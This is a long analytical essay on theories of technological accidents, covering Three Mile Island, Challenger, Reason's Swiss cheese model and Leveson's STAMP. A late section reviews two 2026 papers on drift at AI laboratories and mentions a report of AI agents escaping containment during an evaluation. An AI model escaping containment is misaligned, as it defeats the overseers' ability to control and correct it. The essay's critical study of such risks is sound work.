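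Together, they gave the operators a plausible but wrong picture. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the level in the pressurizer rose even though the reactor was losing water. No instrument showed the water level around the core. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that nobody had seen a need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff assumed that if there was enough water in the pressurizer, there was enough around the core. They also feared that the pressurizer would fill completely and lose its cushion of steam, in which case a shock could break the pipes. So they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

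The core was soon partly uncovered. Its metal cladding reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned or exploded inside the containment building. More than half of the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong. Even so, later studies of this accident, Perrow's main example, found no detectable health effects among the roughly two million people nearby, whose average radiation dose was about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

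The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put much more weight on the operators. It concluded that their mistakes had turned what should have been a minor incident into an accident, and that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the emergency water on. Perrow does not count their reduction of the water among his four failures, because they did what they had been trained to do. A count of failures always depends on choices like this. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six failures.

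Perrow notes that the operators had to decide about the water before they could know what kind of leak they had. Later events provide some evidence for his reading. After the accident, the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, told other plants to keep the water on. Several months later, operators at one of those plants followed the new instructions, with dangerous results, and the rule went back to something closer to the old one.

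### The argument for inevitability

Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because of how they arise, not how often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in *Normal Accidents*. His argument that such accidents are inevitable in some systems has several steps, some much stronger than others.

Perrow's argument begins with the claim that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. For example, staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that one or two would sometimes be in the wrong position for no good reason.

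Failures can also combine, and there are far more combinations than anyone can study. A thousand components make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The components in most of these groups don't affect one another, so the figures exaggerate the problem, but they show how designers can check every component and still miss a dangerous combination. The nuclear industry trained its operators only for accidents that designers had planned for, which generally had one major cause. Perrow thought there was a good reason for this, since nobody could train operators for all the others.

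Engineers add safeguards such as backup pumps, alarms and extra valves, but Perrow thinks these make a system more complex and so create new ways for failures to interact. One of his examples is the American missile warning system. A device continually sent test messages to the command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, some of the zeros became twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Headquarters had no monitor to show what the device was actually sending, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could not see what their valve was doing.

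Tight coupling reduces the time people have to understand the problem. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while designs from other manufacturers allowed 15 or 30.

None of this yet makes an accident inevitable. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short critical note, objects that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and that conditions do not produce an accident until some event sets it off. Perrow's first step supplies the events, since small failures happen all the time. But he also needs enough operating time for the wrong ones to coincide. If each plant has a probability *p* of a system accident in a year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* plant-years is:

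*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a hundred plants run for thirty years, which is 3,000 plant-years. The chance of at least one accident is about 26 percent if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and about 95 percent if *p* is 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, the same plants would need about 300 years to reach 95 percent. So an "inevitable" accident could be one that is very likely within thirty years or one that probably won't happen in that time, and Perrow's argument is consistent with either.

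The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. Suppose it starts at 1 in 1,000 and the industry learns enough to reduce it by 10 percent every year. The expected total number of accidents among a hundred plants over all future years is then 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, and the chance of at least one accident never rises above about 63 percent. An accident is certain in the long run only if the risk does not fall toward zero fast enough.

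Perrow concedes in *Accidents, Normal* that many systems started out complex and tightly coupled, that almost all of them became more linear or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants may do the same in time. No accident at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island in 1979 has been as serious, which is consistent with this. But a hundred plants with a constant *p* of 1 in 10,000 would probably also have had no such accident over that period, so the record does not show that the risk fell.

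Even more has to go wrong for an accident to become a catastrophe. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a similar disaster, because that also requires the right wind, a population nearby, flimsy housing and no warning. Perrow mentions a cloud of explosive vapor that spread over a Florida suburb at night, when there were no cars around to provide a spark. He still concluded that people should abandon, scale back or completely redesign systems that could kill hundreds at once, because he considered how bad the worst outcome could be as well as how likely it was.

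### Organizations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied the same kind of technology and drew a more hopeful conclusion. They looked at organizations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and thought that others could learn from these "high reliability organizations". The organizations put safety first, trained constantly, studied their mistakes and used backups for people as well as machines. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

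Roberts suggested that an organization qualifies as one of these if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that almost any organization would pass this test, because one can imagine a dangerous plant failing at every second of the day. They would compare accident rates instead, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

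Their more important reply is that the systems in these studies were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how the sectors interact and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The carriers were training in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini also wrote that people in high reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." If so, few interactions can surprise them, which means the interactions are not complex in Perrow's sense. On this reading, the good records support his theory, or at least do not count against it.

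This defense becomes circular if researchers call a system loosely coupled because it has few accidents, since no safe system could then count as evidence against Perrow's theory. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have inferred some positions on his chart from a rough idea of how often system accidents happened in each industry, and calls this a "possible circularity." The argument about air traffic control mostly avoids this problem, because anyone can check sectors and distances between aircraft without looking at accident records.

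Leveson and colleagues think the chart also fails as a prediction. Commercial aircraft rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, yet both are in the complex and tightly coupled corner. Mining is outside that corner but has always been dangerous. Perrow can fairly answer that mining accidents are mostly component failures and that his theory is about a different kind of accident. Leveson and colleagues also complain that he groups refineries and chemical plants with safe manufacturing, but this seems mistaken, since his chart lists chemical plants separately, next to nuclear plants. The aircraft and the weapons are still a real difficulty for the chart, and so is their point that designs vary within an industry. Spacecraft engineers, for example, use conservative, loosely coupled designs, although the chart puts space missions in the complex and tightly coupled corner.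 It would be better to classify particular designs than whole industries.

### Whether safety has to add complexity

Leveson and colleagues also criticize the part of Perrow's argument about safeguards. They agree that redundancy makes a system more complex, can encourage people to take risks and sometimes causes the accident. Dulac and colleagues cite the loose zirconium in the Fermi reactor as an example. But redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and in their view one of the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, build interlocks that make a dangerous action impossible, or give two cables different plugs so that nobody can swap them. Several of these measures make a system simpler.

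Engineers also don't have to predict every sequence of failures. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. This is probably the best answer to the argument from combinations, because one measure can deal with a class of outcomes whatever their causes.

Perrow could reply that people choose complex and tightly coupled designs because they are efficient. He describes Canadian reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. He says American power reactors are scaled-up versions of a smaller, safer naval design. Some coupling also comes from nature. No design can stop fission products from giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, although a design can give operators more time to remove it.

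The two sides are closer than they sound. Perrow himself recommended making dangerous systems more linear and more loosely coupled, which is much of what Leveson and colleagues want engineers to do. If that is feasible at an acceptable cost, accidents are inevitable only in the designs that people choose to keep. Leveson and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow doubted that companies and governments would pay for them. That is a disagreement about money and power, and no analysis of valves will settle it. (Leveson also objects that an accident need not involve any failure at all, which is the starting point of her own theory.)

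### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, which had both strong reasons to be careful and complex, tightly coupled technology. If high reliability theory was right, the organization running it would have learned from its mistakes and put safety first. According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found that training was ineffective, that people often failed to learn from accidents, and that production pressure, "macho" values and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. He judged that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better.

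Sagan's evidence is more persuasive about how the organization behaved than about how close it came to disaster, because no accidental nuclear war or detonation occurred. Leveson and colleagues observe that one can read the same near misses as proof of how lucky everyone was or of how well the defenses worked. The false missile warning supports both readings. A safeguard produced it, but commanders recognized it as false in less than three minutes because satellites and radars separate from the faulty device had detected no launch.

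Sagan also changed the theory by giving a larger role to the limits of what people in organizations can know and to groups that pursue their own interests. Perrow welcomed both additions and wrote that he should have stressed them more. Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that changes like these replace the theory instead of expanding it. He has a point, since an explanation based on competing interests could apply to a loosely coupled system too.

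### Which accidents the theory covers

Hopkins also objects that the theory applies to a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that it is of little use for policy. Perrow's own writing supports the complaint about definitions. The chart puts mining on the complex side and marine transport on the linear side, but the encyclopedia article describes mining as linear and lists marine transport among complex and tightly coupled systems. These may be borderline cases, but nobody can say where the border is without a way to measure complexity or coupling.

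The main example is open to doubt as well. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) contrasts Perrow's technological explanation with an alternative. The findings of the President's Commission give such an alternative plenty of support. More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the misleading rise in the pressurizer and sent his analysis to the reactor's builder and the regulator. After the similar event at Davis-Besse, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo went from office to office for months. Eventually one of the engineers asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant.

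Even the general likelihood of such an accident was arguably known. The Commission calculated from a 1974 government study that an accident like this one was to be expected at American plants by 1979. Perrow cites the same study as finding that core melts were virtually impossible, so people evidently interpreted it differently.

Perrow replies that warnings look clear only afterward. Plants sent the regulator some 2,000 reports a year, and nobody could have known which of them described the next accident. That is a good reason not to think the engineers were stupid. But if specialists had described the sequence in writing, "unanticipated" can only mean that the people in the control room did not anticipate it. The boundary between system accidents and component failure accidents then depends partly on whether written warnings reach the operators.

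A further problem is that Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, describes a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and failures interact anyway, whereas the 1984 definitions do not require anyone to try hard. Three Mile Island would not meet the 2012 definition, because *Accidents, Normal* says that people at all levels of the company that ran the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Staff had taken three emergency pumps out of service two weeks earlier and left them out, in violation of federal rules. Perrow called the accident normal on the grounds that it would have happened eventually even at a careful company. The accident itself can't confirm this, because the claim is about what would have happened at a different plant.

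Perrow denied that the loss of *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and all four were clearly avoidable. In 2012 he said the same of the Fukushima meltdowns and the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thought complexity and coupling had contributed to such disasters, but management failures had caused them. These judgments rebut the charge that he excused bad management by blaming complexity. They also weaken the case for treating system accidents as the main danger, since these famous disasters were not system accidents by his definition.

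## Accidents that organizations could have foreseen

Perrow kept *Challenger*, Bhopal and the *Exxon Valdez* out of his theory because managers and designers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Other researchers made such disasters their main subject. They usually call them organizational accidents, meaning accidents whose causes include decisions, pressures and habits across an organization.

The terms "organizational accident" and "system accident" classify accidents by different features, though writers often treat them as synonyms. "System accident" describes how the failures combined, while "organizational accident" describes where the causes lie and applies whether or not anyone could have foreseen the result. Three Mile Island was plausibly both. The Virginia bus crash was an organizational accident because the company had no way of keeping exhausted drivers off the road, but it was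 not a system accident, since the way a sleeping driver causes a crash is simple.

### Collapsed precautions and lined-up holes

*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters and found that several conditions preceded all three. Institutions held rigid beliefs about where danger lay, ignored complaints from outsiders, and focused on "decoy" problems, which were real but drew attention away from a worse one. In one of the disasters, at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of coal waste that local people had complained about slid onto a village school.

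Turner's definition of a disaster depends on those beliefs. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese teaching slides on the 1997 edition of his book, defines a disaster as an event, concentrated in time and space, that threatens a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of one. It has major unwanted consequences and happens because precautions that people had accepted as adequate collapse. Surprise is therefore part of the definition. But the slides point out that knowledge of hazards is unevenly spread, so a disaster may surprise the managers but not the neighbors. Turner called this a failure of foresight because somebody usually had the relevant information, but it did not change what the institution believed.

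The psychologist James Reason named organizational accidents and created the best-known image of how they happen. Reason (1997), in *Managing the risks of organizational accidents*, distinguishes them from individual accidents, such as a fall from a ladder. Individual accidents are far more common, and people tend to blame them on the person involved. Because dangerous technologies have many defenses, Reason needed to explain how a hazard gets through all of them. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares each defense to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

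The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the bus driver falling asleep. Latent conditions, such as Sky Express's failure to check its drivers' logbooks, come from earlier decisions by designers, manufacturers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years.

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) explains why the holes in the Swiss cheese model line up. He argues that only an organization's culture is pervasive enough to open gaps in every layer of defense and keep them open. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes the model as an older picture in which failure is random, which is a fair criticism of the diagram but not of Reason's account.

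Suppose a plant has four layers of defense and each misses one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss the same hazard one time in 10,000. Suppose a second plant is badly rushed one week in ten, and each of its four layers misses 55 percent of hazards in those weeks and 5 percent in the others. Each layer still misses one hazard in ten on average, but all four miss the same hazard about one time in 110, more than ninety times as often as in the first plant. An inspector who checked each layer's yearly record separately would see no difference between the two plants.

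### Challenger, one approval at a time

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the steel segments of its two booster rockets to keep burning gas from escaping. That morning was very cold, and a joint leaked. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued on a conference call against launching in such weather, but managers had decided to go ahead.

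According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed managers for failing to prevent "a predictable accident," because they had known or should have known that the booster joints were hazardous. Vaughan at first believed something similar. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she chose *Challenger* as an example of organizational misconduct. More than a year into the work, she checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. She then dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 on.

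The designers had expected that no hot gas would touch the O-rings. In November 1981, the shuttle's second flight came back with a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and most of the next flights returned with undamaged rings. Then, in February 1984, a flight returned with damage in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Based on this 0.005-inch margin, the problem report concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches."

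The damage limit had risen from zero to 0.090 inches, and further damage within it now counted as normal. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot blew past a primary ring and heat reached the backup ring behind it. That July, after a backup ring had eroded, NASA put a formal launch constraint on the boosters, which the Presidential Commission found that the project manager regularly waived. Of the 15 flights from February 1984 to mid-January 1986, 12 came back with damage or signs of heat on at least one booster seal, though all 15 crews landed safely.

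Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly treated the damage as a sign of danger, analyzed it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the shuttle returned, that decision became a precedent for the next one. She calls this process the normalization of deviance, though the people involved saw nothing deviant in it. The signals reached them one at a time. Some were mixed, because a clean flight would follow a damaged one and the latest repair would seem to have worked. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to be a fluke. Later the damage became so routine that it no longer seemed notable.

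Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody broke the sequence. The first is that safety competed with cost and schedule. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as an efficient vehicle, and its engineers, like most engineers, took this competition for granted. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive. The second is what she calls structural secrecy. Everyone knew about the damage, but a day of argument at the lowest level of review became two pages and ten minutes at the top. NASA's outside safety regulators visited only occasionally and relied on its engineers to say which problems were serious.

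The pattern repeated on the conference call, with the cold as another anomaly. No shuttle had flown with its joints below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and *Challenger*'s were at 31 degrees.

Vaughan's strongest evidence is about what words meant at NASA. A waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review, though to the Commission "waiving" a constraint sounded like ignoring it. "Acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, had earlier agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

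She is less fair to the Commission about Leon Ray, a NASA engineer. She faults it for reporting that Ray called the design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that "no change" was unacceptable and listed remedies. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes his memo correctly. Some of the early warnings were also as blunt as the Commission made them sound. It found that Ray had written a January 1979 memo, signed by a branch chief, that described Thiokol's view that the joint was adequate as "completely unacceptable."

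Boisjoly had a different objection to Vaughan's manuscript: "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is reasonable, because if culture and structure completely explain the launch, it is hard to explain why some of the engineers, who shared both, argued against it.

### What Perrow and Vaughan disagree about

Turner, Reason and Vaughan describe accidents in which warnings existed and people discounted them. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a different kind, the "quintessential" system accident, in which there is no production pressure, nobody does anything seriously wrong, and no one could have anticipated how the failures would interact.

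Vaughan's account of *Challenger* is closer to this ideal case on wrongdoing than Perrow's own. Perrow thought managers had made large mistakes, while Vaughan found that people had followed the rules. They differ over the other two conditions. Production pressure shaped the shuttle program from the beginning, and the engineers had measured the damage for years.

The difference affects what to do about dangerous technology. If warnings usually exist, an organization can protect itself by giving safety staff independence and letting them stop a launch. Otherwise, the remedies are to redesign the technology or give it up. But warnings look clear only afterward, as Perrow pointed out about Three Mile Island. Shortly before a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, government inspectors declared the plant very safe. After the release, they called it an accident waiting to happen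 and fined the company.

*Challenger* also involved an interaction that resembles those Perrow studied, because a safety check was apparently damaging the seals it tested. Before each flight, technicians forced air between the two rings to test the seals. NASA officially raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984. The air apparently blew holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. One of the first nine flights came back with damage in the joints between booster segments, and six of the next 15 came back with damage or signs of heat there. This interaction did not make *Challenger* a system accident, however, because a Thiokol engineer had worked out the connection between the test and the damage by April 1984.

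Turner, Reason and Vaughan answer the four questions from the bus crash in similar ways:

| Question | Turner | Reason | Vaughan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, event or loss? | An event with major losses | A hazard reaching people and harming them | An event that ends years of decisions |
| Unintended by whom? | Everyone who trusted the precautions | Managers and front-line workers | Everyone in the organization |
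| Where does the cause lie? | In shared beliefs, often across several organizations | In earlier decisions plus acts on the spot | In an organization's culture, structure, budget and politics |
| Unforeseen or blameless? | Unforeseen, though the information existed | Neither | Unforeseen by insiders, and a mistake rather than misconduct |

The word "accident" causes trouble in the last row. Vaughan's *System Effects* begins with a dictionary definition that includes chance and a lack of intention, and objects to the part about chance. She argues that the losses of *Challenger* and of *Columbia*, a second shuttle that broke up in 2003, were unforeseen but followed a pattern, and that NASA might have prevented both. Elsewhere she readily calls *Challenger* an accident, because there she is denying that anyone did wrong on purpose.

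### Two papers about AI developers

In 2026 two papers applied this tradition to the companies that build AI. *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July, argues that before disasters, people usually knew of the hazards and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. It rejects the idea that disasters are freak events produced by unforeseeable interactions.

The paper draws six lessons from past disasters. One of its clearest examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors withdrew their money. The paper describes similar habits in AI companies that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, rush products out because of a supposed race, and give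 safety reviewers no veto over releases.

Some of its other examples don't support the general claim. One is a medical program that used patients' past costs to estimate how sick they were. In the United States, less is spent on Black patients for the same illness, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but didn't foresee that their choice of measure would cause it. The badly chosen objective makes this a machine learning accident of the 2016 kind, and nobody had ignored a known hazard. Another of the six lessons, that safe components can make an unsafe system, relies on Perrow and on unforeseen interactions. The paper gives no count to support "usually known", though it may be true of the famous disasters.

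Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September, make a narrower argument. They take four mechanisms of drift from the literature, illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and look for each at the leading AI laboratories:

| Mechanism | In past disasters | At AI laboratories |
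|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule | Companies race each other, and the United States races China |
| False assurance from success | Flights that survived seal damage | Models pass benchmarks and cause no catastrophe after release |
| Structural secrecy | Information at Three Mile Island that never reached people able to use it | Safety findings may not reach or change release decisions |
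| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies |

The last row is the easiest to check, since the companies publish their policies. As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues rely a good deal on researchers who resigned and said that products had taken priority over safety. They also cite OpenAI's report that AI agents escaped containment during an evaluation in July 2026. The report is evidence of a hazard, but it does not by itself show that anybody had grown used to it.

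They think AI laboratories are worse off than their predecessors because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the past now operate together. Vaughan's research at NASA contradicts this account of the past, because she found schedule pressure, reassurance from safe landings, structural secrecy and safety staff who lacked independence at the same time.

The concept is also hard to apply to a young industry. Because NASA started with a written expectation of no damage, Vaughan could show that its standard had moved. AI developers have few settled standards to depart from. Barkett and colleagues recognize this and find it alarming, because whatever the industry does becomes the norm. That may well be dangerous, but it is different from drift and would need different evidence.

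### Counting only the disasters

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happened because people had died or a reactor had melted down. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure, but this limitation is more serious than their wording suggests.

In a hypothetical group of 200 organizations, ten have a disaster, and nine of those ten had drifted beforehand. A researcher who studies only the disasters will conclude that drift is very dangerous, but the ten disasters look the same whether or not that is true. If 100 of the 200 organizations had drifted, the conclusion is right, because 9 percent of them had a disaster, against 1 percent of the rest. If 180 had drifted, drift made no difference, because the disaster rate was 5 percent both among those that drifted (9 of 180) and among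 those that didn't (1 of 20).

There is some reason to fear the second version. According to the textbook chapter *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, Reason himself stressed that all organizations have latent conditions. Barkett and colleagues cite as support a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation and nuclear power. The review does show that drift is common, but this also means that many organizations drift without having a catastrophe, at least so far. NASA, for example, flew 87 shuttle missions between the loss of *Challenger* and the loss of *Columbia*.

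Perrow warned in *Accidents, Normal* that investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them, but no one investigates the plants that had both conditions without an accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have made the difference.

The *Challenger* records contain a small example of the same mistake. The Presidential Commission printed two graphs of seal damage against temperature. One shows only the flights with damage. Seven flights had damage in the joints between booster segments, at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees, and they suggest no clear pattern. The other graph adds the flights without damage, which makes the danger of cold easier to see. All four launches below 65 degrees had damaged or heated seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones (the condition of the seals on one of those 20 is unknown because its boosters sank).

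Vaughan's account of *Challenger* is still good evidence about that accident, even without a comparison group, because she used documents written at the time to trace how each approval led to the next. She also ended her 1996 book, published seven years before the *Columbia* accident, by warning that NASA was again under the same pressures. A correct warning about one agency is some evidence, but it can't establish a rate for other organizations, let alone for AI companies.

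Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun," and that loosened safety policies and staff departures are equally consistent with companies learning as they go. One of the two ways they propose to find out more about the laboratories is to collect testimony from people who left. This would repeat the selection problem, since people who were content with their employer's safety work have less reason to leave and testify. The Presidential Commission did something similar when it took testimony from the seven engineers who had opposed the launch and none of the eight others on the call.

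Their other proposal, to track every revision of the companies' published safety policies, is better because it doesn't select companies by outcome and anyone can do it now. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. Sometimes the two will be hard to separate, though. When a rival releases a more capable model and nothing terrible happens, the release creates competitive pressure but is also some evidence, however weak, that such a model is safe to release.

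## Accidents in which no part breaks

After most of the disasters in the previous sections, investigators could point to a physical failure, such as a stuck valve or an eroded seal. Nancy Leveson, the systems engineer who thought Perrow too pessimistic, starts from accidents in which almost nothing breaks. One happened at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day, when catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that the oil in a gearbox was low. It sounded the alarm and left the settings unchanged, as programmed. The cooling water stayed at a low rate, the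 reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

Leveson writes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that no component failed here. That is slightly too strong, because low oil in a gearbox is a fault of some kind, and so is a sensor that wrongly reports it. But low oil doesn't overheat a reactor, and the damage came from a rule that the computer followed correctly.

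### An accident is a loss

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* defines an accident as an event involving "an unplanned and unacceptable loss." The loss need not be physical. Her slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, list failed missions, damaged reputations, delayed product launches and legal trouble, as well as losses that somebody causes on purpose. Since an attacker plans the attack, "unplanned" has to mean unplanned by the people who run the system or depend on it. If a criminal hacks a cleaning robot and makes it smash a vase, that is an accident for Leveson but not for Amodei and colleagues, who treat security as a separate topic.

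In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise analysts to ask a system's stakeholders what they value and to turn each answer into a loss to prevent. The handbook's tutorial mostly avoids the word "accident" because some industries use "mishap" or "adverse event" instead. Because stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable, an event can count as an accident in one analysis and not in another. Google's insulting photo labels would count if the analysts asked the people in the pictures, but might not if the analysts asked only about injuries and broken equipment.

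### How control breaks down

In Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a problem of control, and an accident happens when nothing keeps the system's behavior within safe limits.

An analyst first identifies the losses, which at the English plant might be injured neighbors and polluted air, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. A toxic release is a hazard even when the wind carries it away from the town, because engineers can control the release but not the wind. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though people can die in flight, because an aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose.

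Engineers then restate each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "the reactor must not release its contents," and work out what it requires of each part. For the English reactor, Leveson derives the constraint that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts flowing into the reactor. The software must therefore open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The order matters because an alarm can freeze the settings at any moment. If that happens after catalyst has entered but before the water reaches full flow, the reactor can be left with too little cooling.

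A controller is anything that enforces a constraint, such as a program, an operator, a manager, a regulator or a legislature. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, feedback about its state, and a model of how the process works. The model may contain only one or two variables, as a thermostat's might, or a great many, as an air traffic controller's does. A controller uses this model to choose its actions, so if the model no longer matches the real process, an action that is sensible according to the model can still cause an accident.

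Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the control system registered the plane as still in the air. Thrust reversers help an aircraft stop but are dangerous in flight, so the system kept them locked. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the plane forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

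An investigator who uses STAMP looks for where control failed. The controller may have given the wrong command or none, something may have prevented the command from taking effect, or the feedback may have been missing, late or wrong. The investigator then asks the same questions about the people who supervised that controller, and so on up to the government. On *Challenger*, the O-rings were supposed to control hot gas, and the flight reviews were supposed to control the decision to launch. Reports of damaged rings were feedback that the reviewers handled badly. In STAMP, a broken part is one possible cause of inadequate control.

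STAMP is so broad that it is hard to imagine evidence against it as a theory. If anything that could have prevented a loss counts as a control, practically every accident is a case of inadequate control. It makes more sense to judge STAMP as a method for finding causes. Leveson and Thomas, who are hardly neutral, report that in every comparison so far, the hazard analysis based on it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. A longer list of scenarios is a reasonable thing to want from a hazard analysis, though it doesn't guarantee fewer accidents.

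### Reliable and unsafe

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while it leaks poison. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. An operator can be unreliable but safe, for example by ignoring a procedure that would have caused an accident.

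Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars in December 1999 and was never heard from again. It was supposed to slow down using a parachute and then engines. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so each leg had a sensor to detect the ground. The sensors also produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted a signal as a landing if it lasted for two consecutive readings. A false signal could last that long.

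Leveson and Thomas add that the programmers had the software start reading the sensors early to spread out the processor's work. Nothing cleared a false reading before the engine shutoff became active, so the engines stopped about 40 meters above the surface. The sensors behaved normally, and the software met its requirements. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) reports that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking that the software would ignore false readings.

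This explanation is a reconstruction, since the lander sent no data during its descent. Investigators thought it was the probable cause but also found other explanations plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. People on the project also made ordinary mistakes. According to *Testimony of Thomas Young*, technicians had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly for a system test, and nobody repeated the test with the right wiring. Before the landing, a review team had even listed a false touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but a description of the software's design and testing reassured them.

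A small calculation shows why better parts may not help much. Let *f* be the chance that some part fails, *a* the chance of a loss if one does, and *b* the chance of a loss when every part works. The chance of a loss is:

*L = fa + (1 − f)b*

Suppose a part fails on 2 percent of missions, and half of those missions end in a loss, as do 3 percent of the missions in which no part fails. The overall chance of a loss is then 3.94 percent. If no part ever failed, it would still be 3 percent, about three quarters as high. Reliability engineering tries to make part failures less frequent, while Leveson wants engineers to work on the losses that occur without a part failure as well.

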